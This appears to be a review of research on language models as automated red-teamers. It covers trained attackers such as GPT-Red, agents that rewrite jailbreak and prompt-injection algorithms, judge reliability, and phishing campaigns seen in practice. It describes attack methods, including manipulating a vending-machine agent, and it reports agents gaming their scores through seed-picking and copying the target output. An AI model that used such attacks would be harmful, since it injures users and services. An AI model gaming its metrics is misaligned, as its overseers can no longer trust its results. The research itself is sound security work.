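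GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 after the same number of tests on the target, so part of its advantage was better use of each query. It also tended to run more tests. Training had apparently made it more persistent as well as more skilful. Persistence was also one of the traits that set Grok 3 Mini apart from other attackers.

The comparison with people is harder to interpret because OpenAI doesn't state how many attempts the human figure of 13% covers. In the original competition, people's successes grew roughly in proportion to their attempts. GPT-5.5 matched the human figure with a single attack, which suggests that the figure also describes something like a single try. Wallace and colleagues add that their result doesn't show GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, because people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

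Another test used ten tasks in which the attacker had to get a coding agent to leak data. The attacker could move between tasks and apply what it had learned on one to the next. GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red each had three runs. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier tasks but stopped making progress on the harder ones, while GPT-Red continued to improve. Ten tasks is a small sample, but the pattern is informative because a comparison using only easy targets would have shown almost no benefit from GPT-Red's training.

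GPT-Red also attacked a real AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise in. It then got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and is testing new safeguards.

None of these tests varied the model that the training started from. In a post about protecting its Atlas browser against prompt injection, OpenAI claims that its trained attacker naturally becomes more capable as the underlying models get stronger. That is plausible, since GPT-5.5 was already a competent attacker before training. But OpenAI also gave its successive attackers more computing power, so we can't tell from their improvement how much the stronger starting models contributed.

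### Training a small model

Training can also turn a much smaller model into a useful attacker. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They took their attack goals from garak, an open-source program that tests language models for weaknesses, and left some out of training to test whether the skill would carry over to new goals.

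A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, turned each goal into a varied set of prompts for the attacker and wrote a checklist for judging the results. Qwen3-8B then wrote an attack, a target model answered, and a judge applied the checklist. A successful attack earned 1 point, a failed attack earned 0, and an answer that didn't follow the required format lost 0.2.

The average success rate rose from 33.89% to 85% on goals used in training, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on held-out goals.

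Another version of the attacker reached 37.8% on the held-out goals. The fair figure is 29.35%, because it comes from the version the researchers would have chosen before seeing those results. Choosing the best version afterwards overstates how well the method works.

The two success rates were also measured differently. A large LLM was used to score attacks on the familiar goals, while attacks on the held-out goals were scored with garak's own detectors, which check for fixed patterns in the target's answer. On some held-out goals, both the original and the trained model scored 0 because the automatically written prompts had drifted from what the detector checks for. These zeros lower both averages and make the benefit of training look smaller.

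Still, other evidence suggests that part of what the model learned was specific to its training goals. Success on those goals was highest after three passes through the data, but success on some held-out goals peaked earlier. Padmakumar and colleagues think the model may begin to overfit, or adapt to the particular goals it was trained on, after the first pass.

To see how well the skill transfers between targets, they also trained attackers against Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and the larger Mixtral-8x22B, and tested them against Qwen3-8B and Gemma. The trained attackers beat the untrained one on average across both targets, so the skill was not limited to one model. But on goals seen in training, attackers trained against other models transferred less well to Gemma than to Qwen3-8B. This pattern did not appear on held-out goals.

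The improvement may not all have been in skill. Qwen3-8B had been through ordinary safety training, so some of its early failures may have been refusals or badly formatted answers, both of which reinforcement learning would quickly remove.

### How much of a gain can capability take credit for?

The table converts some of the success rates above to odds, as the capability-gap formula does, to make these effects easier to compare. The tasks, targets and query budgets differ, so only large differences between the rows mean much.

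| Comparison | What mainly changed | Success rates | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers scoring 62% and 80% on MMLU-Pro, from the fitted curve, against a target at 80% | Exam score | 9% to 31% | 4.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, with no stored strategies | Model generation | 9% to 65% | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B before and after training, familiar goals | Training to attack | 33.89% to 85% | 11 |
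| Qwen3-8B before and after training, held-out goals | Training to attack | 20.87% to 29.35% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 with one attempt, GPT-Red with access to the target | Training and feedback | about 13% to 84% | 35 |

Training and feedback can evidently improve an attacker as much as a new generation of models does, without increasing its general capability. But for the small model, the benefit shrank to a factor of 1.6 on goals it hadn't practised, which is less than the curve predicts for a moderate increase in exam score. General capability seems to carry over to new goals better than training on this scale does.

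GPT-Red is an exception, because its 84% was measured on unfamiliar scenarios and goals. It was trained on far more varied tasks than Qwen3-8B and against many defenders, and it could query the target during the test. It also started as a much more capable model. Any of these differences could explain why its skill carried over, but the two studies differ in too many ways to tell which.

How much of the difference between attackers we can attribute to general capability therefore depends on what the experimenters held constant. Panfilov and colleagues kept methods, attempts and willingness as equal as they could, so most of the remaining differences are probably due to general capability or to something that usually comes with it. In Hagendorff's experiment, the attackers had the same instructions but differed in willingness, and most of Qwen3's deficit seems to come from its behaviour. An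 increase in general capability explains little or none of the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red, though GPT-Red might not have learned so much if it had started from a weaker model.

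## Can models devise new attack methods as well as write attack text?

Models can devise new attack methods to some extent. In several studies from 2026, coding agents (LLMs that write and run programs) produced attack programs that beat the published ones they started from. Most of the improvement seems to have come from combining and tuning known ideas, and the agents always had an automatic score to improve.

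### Why a method is worth more than a text

Attack text is a single input for one case. An attack method is a procedure, often a program, that takes a target and a goal and returns a text:

M(target, goal) → x'

If a developer finds x' and trains the model to resist it, the attacker can run M again and get a different text. A method also spreads more easily, because its inventor can publish it as a program that a weaker model or an unskilled person can use.

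How many queries an attack method saves depends on the number of cases. Suppose an attacker needs 50 queries to find a text for each case, or 500 queries to find a method that then needs only two per case. For ten cases, the method takes slightly more queries (520 instead of 500), but for a thousand cases it takes 2,500 instead of 50,000.

The distinction between devising an attack method and writing attack text isn't sharp. The strategies that Kurakin and colleagues' agents stored and reused are somewhere in between, since a model still had to turn each one into text.

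### Breaking published defences

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) was an early benchmark of this ability. It contains 75 defences that researchers had built to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples. For each defence, an agent gets the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how far it may change any pixel. The agent must then write a program that alters the images so that the classifier mislabels them. A defence counts as broken if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its normal level.

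Twenty-four of the defences are exercises from a Google self-study course, which contains real defences rewritten to be short and easy to read. The other 51 are ordinary research code. The researchers searched about 612,000 papers for these and found 211 suitable defences with public code, but most of the code no longer ran.

Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added Claude Opus 4 and a combination of several agents to the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, published in July 2025.

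| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The gap between exercises and real code is far too large to be due to chance. Each Sonnet model leads the other in one column, but by only five defences, which could be due to chance.

Many of the failures had little to do with attacking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 real defences. In 20 of these, it never got the defended classifier running in a usable form, and in another nine it couldn't compute the gradients the attack needs. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions missing from that version.

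The agent's instructions also led it through four steps ending in a well-known attack, so the benchmark mainly tests whether a model can fit a known method to unfamiliar code rather than invent a new one. No scores for models from 2026 seem to be public, and the project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved a great deal since that model's release, so the 37% figure is probably out of date.

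### Rewriting the attack algorithm

In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to invention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6, working as a coding agent, the code and past results of more than 30 published attack algorithms. Each algorithm searches for a short string that makes the target model produce a chosen output when added to the end of a prompt. They asked the agent to improve the search program rather than write the strings itself.

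In each experiment, the agent read the earlier results, proposed a new version of the algorithm, programmed it, ran it and looked at the score. Then it started again, with little human help. The score is a loss, which measures how unlikely the target still is to produce the chosen output:

loss = −ln(probability of the chosen output)

A loss of 0 would mean the target is certain to produce it. Every algorithm had the same computing budget, counted in arithmetic operations, so a new version couldn't reach a lower loss just by running longer.

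The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight filter from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agent practised on a single harmful query, and over 96 experiments the loss fell from 4.97 to 1.19. The researchers then tested the algorithms on 40 queries the agent had not seen. In the first version of the study, the best new algorithm got 40% of them past the filter, compared with at most 10% for the existing algorithms. The revised version reports 80% for the best new algorithm and 47.5% for the best existing one. The existing algorithms also improved, so the researchers must have changed the test or the tuning, but the lead is at least 30 percentage points in both versions. With 40 queries, the margin of error on that lead is about 20 points.

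Towards the end of this run, Claude began to improve the score without improving the algorithm. It looked for random starting points that happened to score well and began new searches from strings it had already found. This lowered the loss on the practice query to 0.03 but didn't help on the unseen queries.

For the transfer test, the agent developed algorithms on three small, older models, using random strings as the target output. A random string has no meaning for an algorithm to exploit, so a lower loss has to come from a better search. The researchers then used the finished algorithms to try to make Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, print one particular word instead of following its user's instruction. The agent's best algorithm succeeded on all 50 test instructions. The best existing algorithm succeeded on 82% after an automatic program had tuned its settings.

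The method transferred here, but the algorithm still had to compute new strings for Meta-SecAlign using the model's gradients. All the Claudini algorithms require such white-box access, so nobody outside the developer can run them directly against a closed model. Panfilov and colleagues give this as one reason they see limited potential for serious misuse.

### Recording why an attack worked

In *Agent Hacks Agents*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) applied a similar loop to two coding agents in everyday use, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each tested with three open-weight models. The attacker had no access to its targets' weights or private instructions. It knew the task and the available tools, and during the search it could see what the target did in response to each attack.

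Here the product of the search is a set of explanations, which the paper calls vulnerability concepts. Before each attack, the researcher agent has to commit to a hypothesis about why the attack should work, including an observation that would prove it wrong. After the attack, another agent reads the record of what happened and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or undecided. The system keeps a concept for later use if it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them from a successful attack, and

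(confirmations + 1) / (confirmations + refutations + 2) ≥ 0.6

Three confirmations and one refutation give 4/6, or 0.67, which is enough. With a second refutation the value drops to 4/7, or 0.57, and the concept fails.

The researchers then froze the concepts and tested them on cases not used in the search. For each case, a model picked a concept and had a single attempt to write an attack from it. On average, 47.0% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 32.8% for the strongest competing search method, although the competing methods had used more queries in their searches.

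That comparison leaves out the ready-made attacks that come with the study's three benchmarks. Replaying those attacks without any search succeeded 37.0% of the time on the same average. The concepts therefore lead them by about 10 percentage points overall, though the ready-made attacks did slightly better on one benchmark.

The results also suggest that an agent can succeed often during the search without learning much that works on new cases. The system includes a critic, an agent that reviews the collected concepts every ten rounds. In one setting, removing the critic barely changed the success rate during the search (from 74.00% to 72.46%) but lowered it by 17.78 percentage points on new cases.

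Some concepts found on one model also worked against others. On average, transferred concepts had 88% of the success rate of concepts found on the target model, though results varied widely between pairs of models.

### New ideas or new combinations?

Panfilov and colleagues report seeing no fundamentally new algorithms. Claude mostly merged parts of published algorithms and then adjusted the settings, and most of the versions it produced were such adjustments. Its most original contributions were ways to get a stuck search moving again, but these didn't produce the best algorithms. In the run with random strings, the best version with such an addition reached a loss of 0.37 on the practice targets, while a tuned merger of older algorithms reached 0.12.

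Tuning alone doesn't explain the results, though. The automatic tuning program had 100 trials on each of 25 existing algorithms, and Claude beat the program's best result by the sixth experiment.

*AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026), a Microsoft paper, tests tuning more directly. It had a coding agent improve a jailbreak program under three sets of rules, with the same agent, target (GPT-4.1) and number of rounds each time. In the last 13 of 30 rounds, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time when the agent could change only numerical settings, 64% when it could also add new prompt templates, and 79% when it could rewrite the program freely. The best single rounds in the last two conditions reached 83% and 85%, so free rewriting mainly made high success more consistent. Each condition seems to have been run only once, and a repeat could change the gaps. The new techniques the agent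 devised in the free condition were again combinations of ones it had started with.

This system needs only ordinary paid access to the models, and producing the study's two sets of jailbreak prompts cost $116. A version of it was the strongest competing method in the comparison by Mao and colleagues.

Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RedDarwin*, do the most to separate new ideas from old ones. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs and had a coding agent revise single methods, combine pairs, and invent methods without a prescribed starting point. Revision improved 44 of the 47 and raised their mean success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. The second figure is probably too high, because the revised methods were tested on the same 50 requests and four target models that the agent used while revising them.

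The researchers also tested the best-scoring methods in each group on new requests and on three models that the agent had never attacked. The table shows the published results averaged by group.

| Group | Methods tested | Success during development | Success on new requests and unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 5 | 50.2% | 37.5% |
| Revised | 5 | 85.1% | 66.1% |
| Combined | 3 | 97.7% | 71.6% |
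| Invented | 3 | 97.2% | 55.1% |

All four groups do worse in the last column, partly because the researchers chose the methods with the highest development scores. But the invented methods lost 42 points, while the combined ones, which started at the same level, lost 26. One invented method fell from 96.5% to 12% against Gemini 3.8 Flash. With only three methods in each group, this is weak evidence that the agent's own ideas fitted its practice targets more closely than older ideas did.

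Whether a working method is original makes no difference to an attacker, but it matters for forecasting. If agents can only recombine published ideas, their progress depends on the supply of those ideas and may slow once they have tried the promising combinations. Panfilov and colleagues advise against assuming such a limit and call their result a lower bound. Their agent could learn only from complete runs, while a human researcher would also test half-formed ideas and look into why they fail. In cryptography, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found two new mathematical attacks mostly on its own, which is some evidence that the limit isn't fundamental, though neither attack affects systems in use.

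### Does a more capable researcher find better methods?

Three of the studies varied the model that does the research. *AutoAdvExBench* ran every model in the same agent software against the same defences. Each new Claude release did better on real code, but OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, each broke only three of the 51 defences, while the older GPT-4o broke five. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier findings that reasoning models need different agent software, so the ranking may partly reflect how well each model suited the software they used.

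The revised version of *Claudini* compares four models on the task with random strings. The last column gives the success rate on the transfer test, where the study reports one.

| Source of the algorithm | Loss on practice targets | Loss on new targets | Success against Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 | 92% |
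| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 | – |
| Best existing algorithm, tuned | 1.70 | 2.45 | 82% |

The losses appear to be averages per token (a word fragment). If so, a loss of 0.26 means the target gave each correct token a probability of about 77%, and a loss of 2.45 means about 9%.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, while GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model when it trained GPT-Red, did clearly worse. General capability therefore doesn't predict this order well. However, GPT-5.5 ran in different agent software. Within eight attempts it also found a shortcut, copying the wanted output into the input, which the researchers then stopped it from using. The shortcut gave the lowest loss on new targets, 0.04, but did worse than the tuned existing algorithm against Meta-SecAlign. A model that exploits loopholes in a score may therefore look like a good researcher until someone tests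 its method elsewhere.

*Agent Hacks Agents* has the cleanest comparison. Mao and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.8 with Qwen-3.7-Max as the researcher and kept the target, test cases and procedure the same. The success rate fell on all three benchmarks, from 85.56% to 70.00%, from 37.50% to 33.93% and from 59.18% to 53.06%. Overall, the attacks worked in 156 of 244 cases with Opus and 134 with Qwen, a difference of nine percentage points with a margin of error about as large. Part of the method's lead over its rivals also came from the stronger model, because most of the rivals had used Qwen. When the method used Qwen too, it tied with the best of those rivals on one benchmark and led by about one point on another and 11 on the third.

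Even this comparison doesn't show that Opus is better at devising methods, because each model wrote its attack texts from concepts it had found itself. Qwen's lower rate could come from weaker concepts, weaker writing or both. Having Qwen write attacks from Opus's concepts would separate the two causes.

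## How much do the results depend on how success is measured?

Success rates for the same set of answers from a target model can differ considerably depending on who or what judges them. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges the same 520 answers from Llama-3-8B. One judge counted 1.9% of them as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%. Disagreements like this can change which of two models scores higher when their results are close, but they are unlikely to explain the largest gaps between attackers.

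### Eight judges and one set of answers

Wan and colleagues first reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming. Of these, 66 report an attack success rate, but only five define harmfulness in their own terms and 23 give no definition. Most of the others borrow a definition from earlier work or leave the decision to the judge.

The researchers then ran two attacks on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely reused collection. The table covers GCG, a program that searches for a string to add to the end of a request. One of the researchers also labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and found 48 successes.

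| Judge | Success against Llama 2 | Success against Llama 3 | Successes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
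| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

The annotator found little difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3 in how often attacks succeed. Attacks on Llama 2 succeed more than twice as often as attacks on Llama 3 when the HarmBench classifier judges them, but the reverse is true when OpenAI Moderation does. Only the difference under OpenAI Moderation is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

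The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks against Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 involved misinformation such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers, 32 of which were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. It checks the answer without the request, and it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

The success rate also depends on the cutoff score. When GPT-4o rated harm from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes, and 1.3% if only a 5 counted.

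These rates are low, so a few disputed answers can change them a lot. The second attack, which changes the target's internals so that it stops refusing, succeeded 66 to 97% of the time. All eight judges scored it above GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A different judge would therefore probably still find a gap between DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 as jailbreak attackers, whose success rates were 90% and 12.86%.

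### When a judge's errors add up

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its precision is the share of its reported successes that people confirm, and its recall is the share of real successes that it finds. Together they give

reported successes = real successes × recall / precision

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested a classifier trained to judge jailbreaks and three LLM judges on 596 answers with human labels. The classifier had a precision of 0.835 and a recall of 0.974, so it counted about 17% more successes than people did. The LLM judges had precisions of 0.81 to 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. The one with the lowest recall would have counted fewer than a tenth as many successes as people did.

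In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, these errors differed between target models, so they could change the ranking of models as well as the success rates. The HarmBench classifier found 17 of 22 successes against Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 against Llama 3, so a correction worked out on one target would be wrong for the other.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time. An attack that never works would still have an ASR@25 of 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that randomly changes characters in a request and tries up to 10,000 versions. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

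The title refers to the finding that judges did little better than chance, but people labelled only answers that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. In Wan and colleagues' data, all eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but 39 of the 48 real successes were among the other 112. Judges seem reliable on plain refusals but much less reliable on the answers that determine the success rate.

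Panfilov and colleagues used a HarmBench judge that gave the attackers no feedback, which removes one source of bias. But the judge checked up to 25 answers per request, and the researchers used each attacker-target pair's highest success rate among the four attack methods. Both choices raise the rates, probably for weak and strong attackers alike, so they are unlikely to have created the upward trend unless stronger attackers get more answers that look harmful but aren't. Because the researchers used the highest rate, averaging in weaker methods can't explain the oddly low 31% at equal scores.

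Kurakin and colleagues avoided most of these problems by testing whether an agent made one exact tool call. Their test ignores the order of letters when comparing text, so it would treat "listen" and "silent" as identical. It may also count an agent as having resisted if the agent calls the tool the attacker wanted but rewords a note. Still, people are far less likely to disagree about whether an agent made a specific call than about whether an answer is harmful.

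### How complete must an answer be?

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AMT-X*, scored every jailbreak twice. Their attacker, Gemini 2.5 Flash, talked to a target for up to 15 turns. A jury of three LLMs then tested whether the answer was complete, whether it contained real values instead of placeholders, and whether it gave specific steps or quantities. The lenient score required an answer to pass at least one of these tests, while the strict score required all three.

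| Run | Lenient success | Strict success | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100.0% | 66.7% | 33.3 |
| B | 97.6% | 69.0% | 28.6 |
| C | 97.6% | 78.6% | 19.0 |

Each run has only 42 attacks, seven goals against each of six targets, so the 95% interval around the 78.6% rate runs from about 64% to 88%. The three runs used identical settings, but their strict rates differ by up to 12 percentage points. Each category of harm has only one goal, so choosing different goals could also change the result.

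A lenient score near 100% leaves little room for a better attacker to score higher. When Shen and colleagues stopped the attack before its final stage, the lenient rate was the same as in run C. The strict rate fell from 78.6% to 71.4%, which is still within the range of the three full runs. The 97.14% that Hagendorff and colleagues got by pooling four attackers also leaves little room for improvement.

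Even the strict rate may be too high, because the jury's scores also guided the attacker during the conversation. The attacker could learn to raise those scores without getting useful help from the target. The jury also only read the answers, so its scores don't measure whether the instructions would work in practice.

A strict score also depends on how capable the target is. Panfilov and colleagues note, from earlier research, that a weak model may agree to help and then give a useless answer. Under a strict score this counts as a failed attack, so a more capable model that refuses just as often would appear easier to break. How useful an answer must be to count as a success can therefore affect whether targets appear to become safer as they improve.

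### What failed templates can show

Low success rates can also be misleading. Recent papers on agents that operate a computer report success rates of 42 to 98% for prompt injection. Saban audited this work and rebuilt several of the published techniques as fixed texts. All 140 browser injections tried on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 failed, including the 40 that used these texts.

All 40 injection attempts failed, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 9%. The agent also completed its ordinary task in only 28 of the 40 trials, so some injections may have failed because the agent couldn't operate the page properly.

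Saban had to write approximations because most of the original texts were unavailable. Four of the six papers in the audit had tested a model that is no longer accessible and had not released the texts that worked. This makes the published rates hard to check, but the 40 failures don't show that the original texts would fail.

Adaptive attacks might still work even if the original templates fail, because an adaptive attacker can search for a text that works instead of relying on a single fixed one. Kurakin and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defences that had looked strong against fixed texts. Success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90% once the attacks could adapt.

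Saban tried a simple automated search that added random strings to the injected text, with five tries at each of 20 combinations of model, task and text. None of the 100 tries worked. The search's only feedback was whether a try had succeeded, and it stopped at the first success, so it had nothing it could use to improve later tries. Its result is therefore close to that of five random guesses per combination. Saban doesn't claim more than that, and thinks a trained attacker with many more queries would be the most likely to break these models.

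The audit attributes the gap between published rates and its own 0% mainly to training, which can produce wording that people would not write. That may be right, but the highest published rate, 98%, was against the older GPT-4o, so the target changed as well as the wording. Differences in what the papers counted as success also explain some of the gap. One headline rate of 58.3%, from a test called WASP, includes agents that only began to follow the injected instruction, while agents carried it out completely in 0 to 17% of cases.

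### Did the meaning survive?

A program can easily check whether a text classifier's label changed, but the new label is an error only if the old label is still correct for the edited text. This is why OpenChat could have the highest success rate in the hate-speech experiment without a cap on edits and the lowest with one.

Suppose an attacker rewrites 100 negative film reviews and the classifier calls 40 of the rewrites positive. If 20 of those 40 really have become positive, the classifier was right about them, and the attack fooled it only 20 times. People need to read the successful rewrites in particular, because a rewrite that changes the meaning is more likely to change the label. If the 60 unsuccessful rewrites all kept their meaning, then 80% of all rewrites did, but only half of the successful ones. Multiplying the 40% success rate by that 80% would give 32%, well above the real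 rate of 20%.

The measure of success can distort a comparison of attackers in either direction. A weak model may seem strong because it garbles the text, while a more capable one may change the meaning subtly enough to get past an automatic check. Using another LLM as the check doesn't solve the problem, since Llama-3-70B accepted texts that kept only fragments of the original. It is better to have several people label the rewrites without knowing which label the attacker wanted, and to mix in some unaltered texts, because people sometimes mislabel those too.

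### What a sound test of scaling needs

Researchers should compare several sizes from one model family to test whether larger or more capable models make better attackers. Models from different developers, and successive versions from the same developer, also differ in their training data and methods. Capability involves more than size, but size is the easiest part to vary while keeping most other things the same.

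The attackers also need equal budgets, which can be measured in queries or in computation. A model with 70 billion parameters needs roughly nine times as much computation per word as one with 8 billion, so the smaller model could make about 219 attempts with the computation the larger one uses for 25. If the larger model succeeds on 2% of attempts and the smaller on 1%, and attempts are independent, the larger has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, and the smaller about 22%. With equal computation, the smaller model's chance would rise to 89%. Queries matter more to an attacker whose account may be blocked, and computation matters more to one who pays for the hardware, so a good test would report success rates for equal queries and for equal computation.

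Refusals need separate treatment because an overall success rate doesn't distinguish them from failed attacks. An attacker model that refuses half the time and succeeds on 60% of the cases it attempts has an overall success rate of 30%, the same as one that never refuses and succeeds on 30%. Researchers can retrain the model to remove refusals, or report the refusal rate separately from the success rate on attempted cases.

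A random-edit baseline shows how much of an attack's success comes from repeated tries at a fragile target. The final test should also use targets that played no part in training or tuning the attack, since attacks can overfit to the targets they were developed on. Every success rate needs a confidence interval so that readers can judge whether a trend could be due to chance.

The table shows how these requirements apply to four studies in which the models plan their own attacks. The last column gives the largest 95% margin of error that sampling alone would produce on a single rate.

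| Study | Several sizes of one family | Equal budgets | Refusals accounted for | Random-edit baseline | Unseen targets | Margin on one rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panfilov and colleagues | Yes | Queries only | Yes, by retraining | No | Yes | ±14 points |
| Kurakin and colleagues | No, successive versions | Queries only | Mostly, through harmless goals | No | Yes, with strategies from an older Gemini | ±10 points |
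| Hagendorff and colleagues | No | Turns only | No | No, direct requests instead | No special training, but pretested instructions | ±12 points |
| Struppek and colleagues | Two models from one developer | Updates only | By leaving out models that refused | No | No special training, one classifier | ±4 points |

Panfilov and colleagues meet the most requirements. They draw uncertainty bands around their fitted curves and test the curves on targets outside the family used to fit them. Hagendorff and colleagues give an interval for each attacker, while Kurakin and colleagues give no intervals.

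All four studies lack a random-edit baseline. Przybyła and colleagues came close, but they used a search program to plan their attacks. For jailbreaks, Best-of-N could serve as the baseline because it already uses random edits, but people would need to check the answers that the judge counts as successes.

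## What could people use such models for, and what has been seen in practice?

People could use language models to get abuse and fraud past filters, to disguise machine-written text, and to plant instructions for other people's AI agents. Experiments support each of these uses to some degree. Outside the laboratory, criminals and state-backed groups use language models widely, but most often for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do. The attacks on AI systems that security companies have found are generally crude, and only a few show signs that a model wrote them.

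### The misuse argument, step by step

The worry about misuse rests on a chain of claims:

1. A public language model supplies the skill to write adversarial text.
2. A program that returns the results to the model and asks for another version supplies the persistence.
3. Each attempt costs very little.
4. People without expertise can therefore attempt attacks that once took specialists.
5. Some of them will, and will do harm.

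The experiments support the claims about skill and persistence fairly well, at least when the attacker gets feedback. Attempts are also cheap, as the simpler attack in *From Insight to Exploit* cost 1.5 cents per text with GPT-4o.

An attacker cares about the cost per success, which depends on the target. If half the texts work, a success costs three cents. Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against itself only about once in 700 to 900 queries, so at an illustrative price of ten cents a query, a success would cost $70 to $90. That would be worth paying to empty a company's bank account, but might not be to promote a website.

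The claim about people without expertise has much less support. Hagendorff's attackers needed instructions that researchers had written and tested. One expert could share such instructions with thousands of novices, so needing them may not be much of an obstacle. But none of the experiments described so far compared novices who had a model with novices who didn't.

Researchers were slow to study whether people would do harm this way outside the laboratory. Kleinberg and colleagues noted in 2023 that comparatively little work had examined what adversarial examples could do in realistic applications.

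### Four uses

People could use language models to get abusive posts past classifiers, harming the targets and others who see the posts. In the 2024 experiment and later ones, models got most hateful posts past a classifier, but many of the rewritten posts had become milder, which defeats the abuser's purpose. The Google and Microsoft reports discussed below describe no case of a model disguising abuse like this. A model would be more useful to someone running thousands of accounts than to someone insulting a neighbour, who can misspell a few words by hand.

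Fraudulent messages harm the people who lose money or passwords and the companies that the senders impersonate. In the self-attack experiments, an LLM misclassified about half to two thirds of rewritten spam messages, but the rewriting had often removed the links and phone numbers that a fraud needs. Security companies have published more detail about the use of models for fraud than about any other use, because they run the spam filters.

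Disguised machine-written text harms teachers, editors and anyone competing honestly against it. Models can evade detectors, especially when trained to do so. It is hard to tell how often people use models this way, because text that evades detection is counted as human writing. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes propagandists who used Gemini to help write articles. Google did not find the resulting content in circulation, either because they never published it or because nobody recognised it.

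Planted instructions harm the user whose agent obeys them, and sometimes third parties, such as a shop that the agent is told to rank below a rival. Besides the experiments with Gemini, Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of two published attack tools on 560 tasks, in which one succeeded on 68.75% and the other on 33.39%. But the target was Qwen3-4B, a very small model, and the researchers suspect that many of the thousands of successful texts were rewordings of a few tricks.

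### What email filters have met

The closest documented case to the laboratory experiments is a phishing campaign that Microsoft (2025) detected and blocked in August 2025. The emails carried an attachment that posed as a PDF and led to a web page probably meant to steal passwords. The file's code disguised its purpose with ordinary business vocabulary and an invisible business chart.

Microsoft concluded that the senders had probably used an LLM to write the disguise. It based this on the code's style and on an analysis by its own AI tool, Security Copilot. The code had wordy names, generic comments and more structure than it needed. This is reasonable evidence, but a verbose programmer or an older code generator could produce similar code. The disguise was partly meant to fool people who glanced at the file. It failed because Microsoft's filter relied on other signs, including a link to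 a domain already associated with phishing.

Microsoft (2026) describes a much larger campaign that used a much simpler trick. Senders of emails offering business loans put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". A reader sees the normal word, but a filter may not recognise it. Microsoft's search for such characters matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day, with a daily peak of 2.37 million.

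Microsoft had built this search to find hidden instructions for AI assistants, but the sample of messages it examined contained none. Nothing in its account suggests that a language model was involved either, and a find-and-replace command would have been enough.

According to Microsoft, checks that didn't depend on noticing the characters, such as the reputation of the sender and of the links, flagged over 99% of the messages. Microsoft doesn't say what happened to the unflagged messages, and 1% of the busiest day's mail would be about 24,000 messages. The senders largely stopped using the trick after mid-May but continued the campaign.

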